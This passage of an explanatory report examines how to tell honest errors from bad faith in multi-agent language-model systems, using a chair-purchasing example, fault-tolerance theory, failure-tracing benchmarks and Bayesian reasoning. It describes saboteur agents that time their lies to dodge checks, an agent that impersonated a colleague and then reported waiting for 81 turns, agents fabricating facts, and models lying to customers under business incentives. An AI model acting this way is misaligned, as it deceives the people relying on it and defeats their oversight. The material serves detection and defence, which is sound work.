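Motive still matters when designing the signatures. To guard against random malfunction, Lamport and colleagues suggest signing each message by multiplying it by a secret number and keeping the remainder after division by a large power of two. A broken processor would produce a valid signature only by luck. An intelligent attacker could work out the secret number from signed messages it had seen, so a system that may face one needs proper cryptography.

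*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups of language-model agents often tolerated more malicious members than the classical limit of one third. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they reached consensus with as many as six of the seven agents (85.7%) malicious. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what a group can guarantee against the worst possible attack. An honest agent can also redo a sum and see that the others are wrong, whereas a lieutenant cannot independently check what the commander told someone else. A purchasing agent that cannot open Seller B's website has the same problem as the lieutenant.

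### When everyone has a reason to cheat

Byzantine fault tolerance works only if the number of faulty participants stays below a limit. That is a reasonable assumption when faults are rare accidents, but a poor one when they come from incentives, which many agents can share. For example, if Seller A pays commission to every price-collecting agent on the market, they all have the same reason to overstate Seller B's price.

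Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, dealt with this problem in services that many independent owners run together, such as a group of students who store backups on one another's computers. Their BAR model divides participants into three classes:

- Byzantine participants may depart from the rules for any reason, whether they are broken, malicious or pursuing some unknown goal;
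- altruistic participants follow the rules even when cheating would benefit them;
- rational participants break the rules only when they gain by it.

Their system needs no altruists. It works if at most (n − 2)/3 participants are Byzantine and all the others are rational. In a group of eight, two can be Byzantine and the other six selfish. The classical minimum for tolerating two Byzantine faults is seven participants, but it assumes that the other five follow the rules regardless of their interests.

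The model distinguishes participants by motive only where a designer can use the distinction. Broken and malicious participants are in the same class because nobody can predict what either will do. Selfish participants are classed separately because a designer who knows what they want can make honesty serve their interests. For example, if a computer signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data under its own signature, the signed messages prove its misbehaviour, and the other members can punish it.

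Silence is harder to punish, because a third party cannot tell whether a computer withheld a message or its accuser is lying. The members therefore refuse service to any peer that fails to send them an expected message. They also impose extra work, which Aiyer and colleagues call penance, on peers they judge to be late. They don't establish why the message was late, so an honest student with a bad connection must do the extra work too. The scheme works only if the penalties stay small enough that honest members still benefit from taking part.

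The firm could take the same approach by paying its supplier a flat fee and forbidding commissions, without deciding whether past errors were deliberate. But Aiyer and colleagues also assume that a trusted authority controls who joins, that each member has a single identity, and that rational members don't collude. An open network of agents may meet none of these conditions. Limiting bad participants to one third offers little protection if one bad actor can register many identities. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a simulated market in which one deceptive principal controls several sellers, each with a separate reputation, and buyers cannot tell from the sellers' names which ones are honest.

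### Three reviewers and a vote

Suppose the purchasing agent asks three reviewers a yes-or-no question, "Is Seller B cheaper?", and follows the majority. It counts the votes itself, so the reviewers don't have to reach agreement among themselves, and two correct reviewers always outvote a faulty one.

In classical designs, Lamport and colleagues note, voting relies on all working processors giving the same output from the same input. Language models don't meet that standard, since even an honest one is sometimes wrong. Suppose each honest reviewer errs 10% of the time. How often the majority is wrong then depends on the cause of the errors:

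- if errors are independent, at least two reviewers must err together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%;
- if errors are perfectly shared, all three reviewers err together 10% of the time;
- if one reviewer always votes for the wrong answer and the other two err independently, a single honest mistake is enough, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

The same vote can also mean quite different things, and adding two more honest reviewers helps in some cases but not in others:

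| Cause | Majority wrong, three reviewers | Majority wrong, five reviewers | Chance that a unanimous vote of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.8% | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| Perfectly shared errors | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| One reviewer always votes wrong | 19% | 5.2% | 0% |

The figure is 0% because a reviewer that always votes for the wrong answer joins a unanimous vote only when the other two are also wrong.

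Mittal argues that language-model agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a large majority can be confidently wrong together. The remedy for such shared errors is a reviewer that uses a different model or a different source, since more copies of the same reviewer add nothing. The remedy for a saboteur is to remove it, which leaves two honest reviewers. They are both wrong at once only 1% of the time and disagree 18% of the time, and when they disagree, the purchasing agent can check Seller B's price itself.

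The purchasing agent therefore can't ignore the cause of wrong output entirely, because voting protects it only if it has already ruled out the causes that defeat voting. Giving more weight to confident reviewers doesn't avoid the problem, since adversaries may falsify their confidence, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out.

### Errors where they do the most damage

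A saboteur that always voted wrongly would soon give itself away, so a careful one would vote correctly on almost everything and save its false votes for the decisions that matter.

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe a network controlled by an adversary as a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast it with Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. In his foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, Schneier (2001) explains that a program for Murphy's computer has to survive only random faults.

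One of Anderson and Needham's examples is a prepaid electricity meter. Customers bought a token that carried an amount of credit and a tariff, the price per unit. The designers protected the amount but not the tariff, so fraudsters made tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent, which kept a meter running almost forever. Random damage to a token would rarely have produced such a low tariff, so a test for accidental faults could easily have missed the weakness.

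For the same reason, an average error rate is a poor guide to losses. Suppose the firm places 99 orders for two chairs and one order for 200 each year, and a wrong price costs it $10 a chair. A supplier that gets the price wrong on a random 1% of orders costs the firm about $40 a year on average. A saboteur with the same error rate can lie only on the order for 200 chairs, which costs the firm $2,000, fifty times as much.

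To put this generally, let p be the probability that the output on a given job is wrong, and let u be the loss to expect if it is, after allowing for the chance that a check catches it. Then:

average loss per job = average p × average u + covariance of p and u

The covariance measures how much errors concentrate on the jobs where they do the most harm. It is zero if errors fall at random, and an adversary tries to make it as large as possible. Honest errors can also concentrate, for instance if large orders involve complicated discount tables, but an honest supplier doesn't move its errors to where checks are weakest.

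An otherwise good check may miss one kind of error. Reading the price at checkout works well when there are two sellers. If the supplier had surveyed 300, the purchasing agent would probably check only the few cheapest. It would catch a falsely low price but miss an inflated one, because that seller would never reach the shortlist. Honest errors will presumably include prices that are too high and too low, while a saboteur can choose to make only the inflated ones, which the check would miss.

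In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) complain that designers of trust and reputation systems for electronic markets often test their systems against simple agents that cheat at random, and seldom ask whether a motivated attacker could defeat the systems.

Well-placed checks can remove much of the difference in cost between honest errors and sabotage. If the purchasing agent verifies every order over 100 chairs and the check always works, the honest supplier's errors and the saboteur's single lie each cost the firm about $20 a year. The saboteur could take more by lying on many small orders, but its error rate would then rise and expose it.

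### A market in which buyers cannot see quality

Checking individual outputs does not settle how the purchasing agent should choose a supplier. Mittal analyses open agent networks as a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In Akerlof's example, buyers of used cars cannot recognise a bad car, or lemon, so they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars withdraw, the average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

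The same could happen to agents that collect prices. A careful supplier spends money on testing and fresh data, but its advertisement looks identical to a careless rival's. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful supplier earns no more than the careless one and has no reason to keep spending. Mittal proves that when claims are free and nobody can verify them, customers cannot use advertisements to tell good suppliers from bad, and no supplier gains by investing in quality.

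Mittal recommends a "Trust Layer", an addition to existing agent protocols with three parts:

- Suppliers publish evidence with their claims. An agent might state that it is right about 91% of the time on a named test, less accurate on long documents, and running a particular software version, with the claim expiring after thirty days.
- Buyers test suppliers on tasks whose answers they already know, or rely on an outside examiner that publishes a record of its tests for others to repeat.
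- The network keeps a record of each supplier's results, and discards old evidence when the model behind the supplier changes.

The design works if pretending to be good costs more than it earns. Suppose customers pay $100 a month more for a supplier they believe to be accurate, and passing a test costs an accurate supplier $20 a month. The accurate supplier gains $80 a month by taking the test, while a careless supplier stays away only if passing would cost it more than $100. Mittal's simulation showed the market recovering when the cost of overclaiming exceeded the gain, but he chose the suppliers' reliabilities himself and used no language models, so the simulation illustrates the theory without testing it.

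A buyer can ignore motive when it uses a test with a known answer, because the test exposes a supplier that cannot do the job, whether the supplier exaggerated knowingly or believed its own advertisement. Motive matters more when the buyer relies on incentives. Mittal describes language models that overclaim as faithfully reporting mistaken beliefs about themselves, yet his proofs assume that suppliers know their own quality and overclaim because they profit from it. Raising the cost of overclaiming cannot deter a supplier that doesn't know it is overclaiming, although it may persuade the company behind it to test its product.

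Capable saboteurs are a bigger problem for the proposal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes adverse selection, in which an agent hides information, from moral hazard, in which it has incentives not to commit fully to the task. The lemons analysis mainly addresses hidden quality. A saboteur that makes no mistakes reading price tables passes the test as easily as an honest supplier does, then lies on the order for 200 chairs.

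Only the record of past results can deter it, and that depends on detection. Mittal estimates the long-run cost of being caught at roughly

δ/(1 − δ) × p × g

where δ is the weight a supplier gives to next month's income relative to this month's, p is here the monthly chance of detection, and g is the monthly gain from a good reputation. With δ at 0.9, a 20% chance of detection makes the cost 1.8 times the gain, but a 5% chance makes it less than half the gain. A saboteur that lies rarely keeps p low. Mittal accepts that the problem may be unsolvable at this level where buyers cannot verify the work or suppliers can discard their identities.

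### A rule for ignoring the motive

The purchasing agent can ignore the motive when the same action is best under every plausible cause, because learning the cause wouldn't change what it does. For example, before the agent orders 200 chairs from one of two sellers, reading both prices at checkout takes seconds and may save $2,000, whichever of the eight causes applies.

The rule applies to one decision at a time, and the same wrong price can lead to several decisions. Once the purchasing agent has placed the right order, it still has to decide whether to use the supplier next month. The cause of the wrong price matters for that decision, because fresh data won't stop a saboteur and a new contract won't remove a planted price.

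Deciding which causes are plausible also takes some judgement about motive. A purchasing agent that relies on a majority vote assumes that its reviewers don't share errors and that none of them is a saboteur. It doesn't need these assumptions if it has a check that works whether errors are independent, shared or deliberate, such as reading the price at checkout.

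## In a chain of agents, can the one at fault be found?

A price may pass through several agents before it reaches the purchasing agent, and the agent that delivers a wrong result is often not the one that caused it. *Failure tracing* means finding which agent and which step caused a wrong result. *Motive attribution* means judging whether that agent erred or acted in bad faith. Tracing has to come first, because the last agent in a chain may have only repeated what it received, in which case its motives don't explain the error.

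*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the order of events matters. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who saw only the renamed account might suspect impersonation, while someone who saw only the end of the run would see an agent waiting patiently. The full log shows that both resulted from one early decision, so the motive for that decision is what needs to be judged.

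### How a wrong price travels

Suppose the firm now divides its purchasing among four agents:

1. A price collector opens Seller B's page, which lists the chair at $110 and a version with armrests at $130. It reads the wrong row, so a false belief forms.
2. The collector sends "Seller B: $130" to a comparison agent.
3. The comparison agent tells the purchasing agent that Seller A is $10 cheaper. It doesn't mention Seller B's price.
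4. The purchasing agent orders 200 chairs from Seller A.
5. Two weeks later, a bookkeeping agent comes across Seller B's catalogue and reports that the firm overpaid by $2,000.

The comparison agent gave bad advice and the purchasing agent placed a bad order, but both acted sensibly on the information they received. The purchasing agent never saw the false figure.

Wang and colleagues traced faults through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and every later point, or hop, at which an agent reused the false information. The median was 5 hops, and the range was 2 to 8. These faults usually occurred early, and most were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%), fabrications (26%), or misread or dropped observations (11%).

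Fabricated facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps, and misread observations after 8.5. Wang and colleagues explain that other agents usually accept and report a fabrication within a few turns, whereas a misreading tends to go through more steps before anything goes visibly wrong. This is plausible, but the median for misreadings comes from only ten runs, and about 23 of the 25 fabrications came from a system whose runs were typically nine steps long, so they had few steps in which to surface. The difference may reflect the systems more than the kinds of error.

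Claude, Anthropic's model, did all the annotation, and nobody has yet measured how closely human annotators would agree with it. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the false belief.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found something similar in debates between language models. They compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones, and 91.2% of the successful debates also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. Fault can therefore lie with more than one agent. If the comparison agent had also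 seen the $110 price and ignored it, correcting either agent would have saved the firm $2,000.

Errors also multiply as they travel. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a team in which agents reuse one another's messages. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from a teammate in one round, and δ the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. If all n agents read one another's messages, a claim that few agents hold will start to spread when

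β(n − 1) > δ

For a decentralised team, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With those values, a claim would spread even between two agents. So the number of agents repeating a claim is poor evidence that it is true, and the agent that repeats it most may not have started it.

### The 2025 starting points

Two pieces of work from 2025 set the terms for most later research. The first is MAST, a taxonomy of failures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. It has 14 failure modes, which Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, describe as the product of more than 150 real failures. The modes fall into three groups:

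- specification issues, such as an agent departing from its assigned role;
- misalignment between agents, such as one withholding critical information from another;
- verification failures, such as skipping a necessary check.

A MAST label describes a symptom, which can have many origins. Wang and colleagues gave 44 runs the label "incorrect verification". The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective instruction in two. The labels don't identify motives either, since an agent that forgot to pass on a warning and one that suppressed it would both be labelled as withholding information.

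The second is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs, each with a human label for the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the chair example, the label would be the price collector at step 1. Of these runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer, and 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new team for each task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original methods found the decisive step in 25.5% of runs in one of these sets and 8.8% in the other.

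The human labels are not a perfect standard. Wang and colleagues compared them with their own findings for 88 runs. The labelled step matched theirs in 40 runs, while they placed the origin of the fault earlier in 37 and later in 11. When they placed it earlier, it was usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step merely acted on it. Some of the disagreement arises because a run can have several independent faults, and *Structural Baselines Matter* cites studies that consider a single labelled step ill-posed.

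In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these 25 failures. They may be right that this agent made an earlier mistake, but they had no way to record that the surrounding software had produced the answer.

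### How newer methods trace an error

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask who was at fault. The model may pick the step that looks most wrong, which is often a later effect of the original error. Newer methods first reconstruct how information moved through the chain.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph in which each step is a point and each arrow shows one step using another's output. Some arrows follow from how the system works, such as the arrow from a request to its result. Others come from content, as when a later step uses an earlier figure. A language model then flags suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and what it affected, and estimates which correction would have prevented the failure.

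In one example, a web agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, and a second agent compared it with another ranking at step 16. The answer at step 19 was that the rankings shared five films, but the correct number was six. The second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the retrieved table, and counted the film below it instead. The table was correct, so the error entered at step 16, when the second agent compared the rankings. The same reasoning would clear the comparison agent in the chair example, because the $130 figure was already in its input.

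In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) sort steps into sources of an error, carriers that pass it on, and the symptom at the end, and set aside errors that agents later repaired. They also look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Without this search, their accuracy in identifying the faulty step on CaptainAgent runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. They use a language model to judge whether a correction would have worked and, like Deng and colleagues, don't rerun anything to confirm the cause.

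Long logs take a lot of compute to read and contain many distracting details. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and distinctive details, such as a number that recurs. It shows the model the steps found this way in detail and the rest in outline. In the chair example, the $130 would link the collector to the comparison agent, and the handoff would link the comparison agent to the purchasing agent, which never saw the figure.

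An *error dependency graph* connects kinds of error rather than individual steps. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, draw an arrow from error A to error B if A usually comes first in runs that contain both, and if B is sufficiently more common in runs with A than in runs without it:

P(B given A) − P(B given no A) > threshold

This shows only a correlation, so they test the most promising arrows. They repair A in a recorded run, let the agent continue from that point with the same tool results as before, and check whether B disappears. The graph then serves as a checklist, since a model that has found A can then look for B. With the graph, one open model's score for identifying kinds of error rose from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100 on one set of runs, but its score for identifying both the kind and the location rose only from 4.6 to 9.5.

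Another approach measures each agent's share of the damage. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run the same task with and without an inserted error and compare each agent's inputs and outputs. To find the agent most in need of repair, they subtract from each agent's decline in performance the part explained by its suppliers' decline. If the comparison agent's work got only as much worse as a bad price would explain, its own share would be zero. The method requires control over every agent in the chain, which a firm doesn't have when it buys services from other companies' agents.

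All these methods need failures with known causes for training or testing, and human labelling is slow. Researchers therefore create failures by *injecting errors*, which means corrupting what one agent does in a run and recording where. Kong and colleagues did this to successful runs and kept those that then failed, which produced 9,533 labelled failures. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 runs with injected errors, covering text, images and video.

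### How often tracing succeeds

By late 2026, the best methods could usually identify the agent at fault but found the exact step of the failure only about half the time. Across all 184 Who&When runs, Deng and colleagues identified the agent in 72.3% and the step in 52.7%, ahead of the seven other methods they tested. Luo and colleagues reached 69.6% and 46.2%, but they gave the tracing model the correct answer to each task. An agent investigating a real failure may not have that answer.

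The table adds results from Liao and colleagues for the two parts of Who&When, and from Luo and colleagues for LongRCA, a benchmark of much longer runs. The last two rows come from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Test runs | Average length in steps | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 52 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
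| Who&When, CaptainAgent | 9 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| LongRCA | 156 | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro, injected errors | 6 | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| TraceElephant, natural errors | 27 | Not reported | 27.1% |

The rows use different methods and models, so small differences between them mean little. On Who&When Pro, the step score can exceed the agent score because it also covers single-agent systems. On the Magentic-One runs, random guessing is right about the agent 12.0% of the time and about the step 4.2% of the time.

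Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because there are far fewer agents than steps. A tracer can therefore name the right agent but point to the wrong message. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an extreme case where GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of Magentic-One runs but the right step in only 6.9%. The step matters more for judging motive, because a purchasing agent that correctly suspected the price collector but examined the wrong message would be looking for a motive behind something harmless.

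Naming the agent may be enough for deciding which one to drop, but the error rate is high. With a tracer that is 72.3% accurate, a firm that dropped whichever agent it named would drop the wrong one in more than a quarter of cases. On LongRCA's longer runs, the firm would drop the wrong one in nearly half.

The high scores on injected errors are a poor guide to performance on natural ones. Duan and colleagues' method found 88.5% of injected errors but only 27.1% of natural ones. Some of that gap arose because the runs with natural errors were longer and there were far fewer of them to learn from. But the score of a language model without special training also fell, from 62.3% to 23.9%. Duan and colleagues' method still found 86.8% of injected errors when the researchers hid the content words. It can't have been checking facts, so it was probably detecting patterns in form that injected errors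 share.

The position of the faulty step can also make a method's score misleading. In one test on Who&When Pro, always choosing the last step was right 49.4% of the time, while Duan and colleagues' method scored 49.0% on systems it had not seen in training. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore judges a method by how much more accurate it is than guessing from position.

None of these figures shows how well tracing would work against an agent trying to avoid blame. The natural failures come from agents that were meant to cooperate, which is a reasonable starting point for a company's own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, judged that most of the risk to organisations at the time came from weak capabilities rather than deception. But a saboteur could choose the steps hardest to connect to the result,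 such as leaving out a warning instead of stating a falsehood.

### A judge that blamed the messengers

Finding the agent at fault depends on distinguishing an agent that believes a false claim from one that only mentions it. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) uses his own earlier experiment to show how easily an automatic judge can confuse the two.

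Rodrigues had three agents plan a trip. One found activities, one booked travel and one gave local advice. He instructed the booking agent to use the wrong destination. A judge model checked each message against six facts about the trip and counted the statements that contradicted them. When the agents could read all of one another's messages, the average share of facts contradicted rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. He had concluded that one agent's error was spreading to its teammates, a claim he had already made in a preprint based on earlier runs.

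He then had three other models re-score 1,832 saved messages. For each fact, they recorded whether the message asserted a wrong value, attributed one to someone else, asserted the right value or didn't mention the fact. A message such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" now counted as a report, not a mistake.

The apparent contamination disappeared when the count included only wrong values that agents asserted as their own. The rate of these was 2.1 percentage points lower when agents shared messages, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 messages from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and one gave the right destination. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

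Simple arithmetic shows how reports alone could raise the score so much. The wrong destination also implied a wrong airport, so it affected two of the six facts. The booking agent's two teammates wrote five of every eight messages the judge scored. If every one of those messages reported the wrong destination and airport, and none endorsed them, the judge's score would rise by

2/6 × 5/8 = 20.8 percentage points

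The actual rise from such reports was 20.4 points. The teammates produced almost the largest increase possible on these facts without adopting the error at all.

The result rests on ten trials with shared messages, and all the labels come from language models, with human labels still pending. The agents' instructions also told them to point out discrepancies, which would have encouraged reporting. With a different model, two of 40 teammate messages did assert the wrong destination. In later trials, the effect of sharing was −5.1 points when both judges had to see an error for it to count, but +1.6 points when one judge was enough. Errors can evidently spread in such a team, but counting mentions doesn't show how often they do.

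The same mistake could harm a firm. Suppose a second price agent writes, "The collector says Seller B charges $130, but the page says $110." A judge that searches for wrong prices would count this against the one agent that caught the error. If the firm dropped agents on that basis, it would lose those most likely to warn it, and agents trained on such scores would learn to keep quiet. A better judge would check what each agent asserts and acts on, as Xie and colleagues do. They count a claim as adopted if an agent states it or relies on it, and exclude mentions that reject it.

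### Relays and what records can settle

An agent that passes on false content in good faith is harder to clear of suspicion than one that reports a teammate's error. It may present the content as its own answer, without any sign that the content came from somewhere else.

Suppose someone who wants to help Seller A plants a false price of $130 on a page that the collector reads, and the collector copies it faithfully. A collector bribed by Seller A might send the same message. Watching for a pattern may not help, because the honest collector will repeat the false price whenever it reads the page, and the error will always favour Seller A. The pattern reflects the attacker's interests, but the collector appears responsible for it. If the planted text includes instructions to other agents, a careless relay may pass those on too, and they will seem to come from a colleague.

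To make training data, Kong and colleagues create failures by altering either what an agent receives or what it produces. In both cases, they label that agent as faulty. The label helps show where the failure entered the team, but an agent misled by altered input is closer to a victim than a culprit. A tracer trained on these labels may learn to blame misled agents as well as culprits.

A *provenance record* can separate some of these cases. It lists where a claim came from, which agents handled it and what each of them changed. For a false price of $130, it might show any of the following:

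| What the record contains | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The page said $130 and the collector sent $130 | The error came from the page | Whether the page was out of date or someone planted the price; whether the collector should have checked |
| The page said $110 and the collector sent $130 | The price changed at the collector | Whether the change was a slip, a misreading or sabotage |
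| The collector sent $130 with no source | Nothing on record supports the price | Whether the collector guessed, invented the price or failed to log its source |
| The collector added a warning and the comparison agent left it out | The warning disappeared at the comparison agent | Whether the omission was careless or deliberate |

The first row makes it unlikely that a relay altered the price. It also means the firm should deal with the page rather than replace the collector.

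Wang and colleagues judged provenance to be the most direct safeguard in 20 of their 95 runs, more often than any other safeguard. Most of those 20 runs involved fabrications, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked. They based this judgment on reading the logs and did not rerun the agents with the safeguard in place. Xie and colleagues did test a related system, which tracks where claims come from as agents exchange messages and intervenes when a false one starts to spread, regardless of why an agent made it. It prevented the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

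A record is only as reliable as whoever writes it. A dishonest collector that keeps its own log can enter $130 as the price on the page, so the firm needs a copy of the page from a tool that the collector doesn't control. Signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a log of sent messages doesn't show what an agent read and left out. When the agents belong to different companies, the firm may have no right to see the logs.

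Even a complete and accurate record may not reveal a motive. If the page listed $110 and the collector sent $130, the firm can trace which agent changed the price and at which step. But the record could look the same whether the collector misread a row or wanted a commission.

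## What evidence separates a mistake from manipulation?

If the records don't make a supplier's motive clear, the purchasing agent can still estimate the probability of bad faith by comparing how often a saboteur and an honest supplier would each produce the same evidence.

### From one wrong price to three

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

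odds of bad faith after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the supplier is acting in bad faith than if it is honest. The starting odds come from the *base rate*, how common bad faith is among comparable suppliers.

Suppose 1% of price-collecting agents secretly work for Seller A. An honest supplier gets 10% of prices wrong, and half of its errors favour Seller A. A hostile supplier gets 50% wrong, and 95% of its errors favour Seller A. The purchasing agent audits past quotes, so it finds every error. The probability that any one quote is wrong in Seller A's favour is 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% for a hostile supplier and 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% for an honest one. The likelihood ratio is 47.5/5 = 9.5, and each such error multiplies the odds by that amount:

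| Errors in Seller A's favour | Odds of bad faith | Probability of bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 9.5 to 99 | 8.8% |
| Two | 90 to 99 | 48% |
| Three | 857 to 99 | 90% |

After one error, the supplier is still about ten times more likely to be honest than hostile.

Evidence of honesty counts too. A correct price is more likely from an honest supplier (90%) than from a hostile one (50%), so about four correct prices cancel out one suspicious error. An error in Seller B's favour halves the odds that the supplier is hostile. On average, an honest supplier makes three errors in Seller A's favour in every 60 quotes. An agent that counted only those three errors would be 90% sure that an honest supplier was hostile.

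Multiplying by 9.5 each time also assumes that an honest supplier's errors are independent. Suppose they come from a lasting bug, such as a stored copy of Seller B's page that never refreshes. After the first error, the second and third are certain. The probability that an honest supplier makes all three is then 5%, rather than 0.05³ = 0.0125%. For the hostile supplier it is 0.475³ = 10.7%, so the likelihood ratio for all three errors is only 2.1, and the probability of bad faith is 2.1%. That is lower than after a single error, because a hostile supplier that lies half the time would probably have got at least one of the three prices right.

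If even one in ten of an honest supplier's errors comes from a lasting bug, three errors raise the probability of bad faith to only 17%, rather than the 90% it would reach if the errors were independent. The purchasing agent should therefore look for a shared cause before it multiplies the evidence from each error. Errors on three unrelated sellers' pages are much stronger evidence than three errors on one page.

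### Hanlon's razor as a claim about base rates

Hanlon's razor is the adage "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) interpret it as a presumption of stupidity when both explanations are plausible, which evidence can override. They consider two defences of it. One is that people are too quick to see bad motives in their opponents, so the razor corrects a bias. The other is that charitable interpretations help people get along, even when they are wrong.

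Neither defence clearly applies to a purchasing agent, because an AI agent may not share the human bias and the firm would rather have the right price than a friendly supplier. That leaves the claim that honest error is more common than malice. Ballantyne and Ditto reject this as a general rule, because some people err from bad motives and others from both bad motives and poor thinking.

The claim is still a good guide when bad faith is rare. At a base rate of 1%, bad faith becomes the more probable explanation only if the evidence is more than 99 times as likely under bad faith as under incompetence. But "adequately explained" is a poor test, because a series of misread rows adequately explains thirty wrong prices, just as one misread row explains one. The test ignores how much better bad faith would explain the same errors.

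Nobody seems to have counted hostile price collectors, but researchers have counted malicious *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a new kind of task. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills collected from two public registries were malicious, or 0.16%. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) judged 206 of 6,309 listings malicious, or 3.3%, and another 132 suspicious.

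The two figures differ partly because Liu and colleagues confirmed each case by running the skill and reviewing it by hand, whereas the higher figure comes from automated scores that human reviewers had not finished checking. Pandey and colleagues also left out the most and least popular skills, and they warn against treating their figures as rates for whole marketplaces. They read 140 of the listings they had judged benign and found no missed threats, but with a sample of that size, there could still be up to about 125 among all 5,971 such listings.

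The choice of base rate makes a large difference to the chair example:

| Base rate of bad faith | After one error | After two errors | After three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16%, as in Liu and colleagues | 1.5% | 13% | 58% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 48% | 90% |
| 3.3%, as in Pandey and colleagues | 24% | 75% | 97% |

Selection can make Hanlon's razor unreliable even where bad faith is rare, because a purchasing agent seldom meets suppliers at random. Suppose ten of 1,000 suppliers are hostile. If the hostile ones answer every request for quotes and the honest ones answer one request in ten, about 9% of the replies come from hostile suppliers. The share of listings that are malicious can also differ greatly from the share of authors who are. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of the malicious skills in their study to a single actor, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*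 (2026) reports that bad actors often upload many malicious skills at once and republish them under new names.

Screening is another kind of selection. Liu and colleagues scanned the text and code of every skill and flagged 4,287. They ran those in isolation with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. If the scan missed no malicious skills, these made up 0.16% of all skills, 3.7% of those flagged and 21% of those that also behaved suspiciously. The researchers did not confirm malice in the other 79% of that last group.

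*Incentives* can defeat the razor more completely. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. In the main test, the policy and the customer's record showed that the customer was owed something, such as a refund. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was owed and scored only the cases it got right. They then gave it a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie.

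Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. The average lying rate across all models was about 24%. A base rate of 1% would be far too low for many of these models under such an incentive. The purchasing agent needs a base rate for suppliers that run on a similar model and have a similar reason to mislead.

### What each kind of evidence predicts

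Six kinds of evidence can help to separate error from bad faith, but each suspicious pattern also has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Expected from honest error | Expected from bad faith | Innocent explanation for the suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
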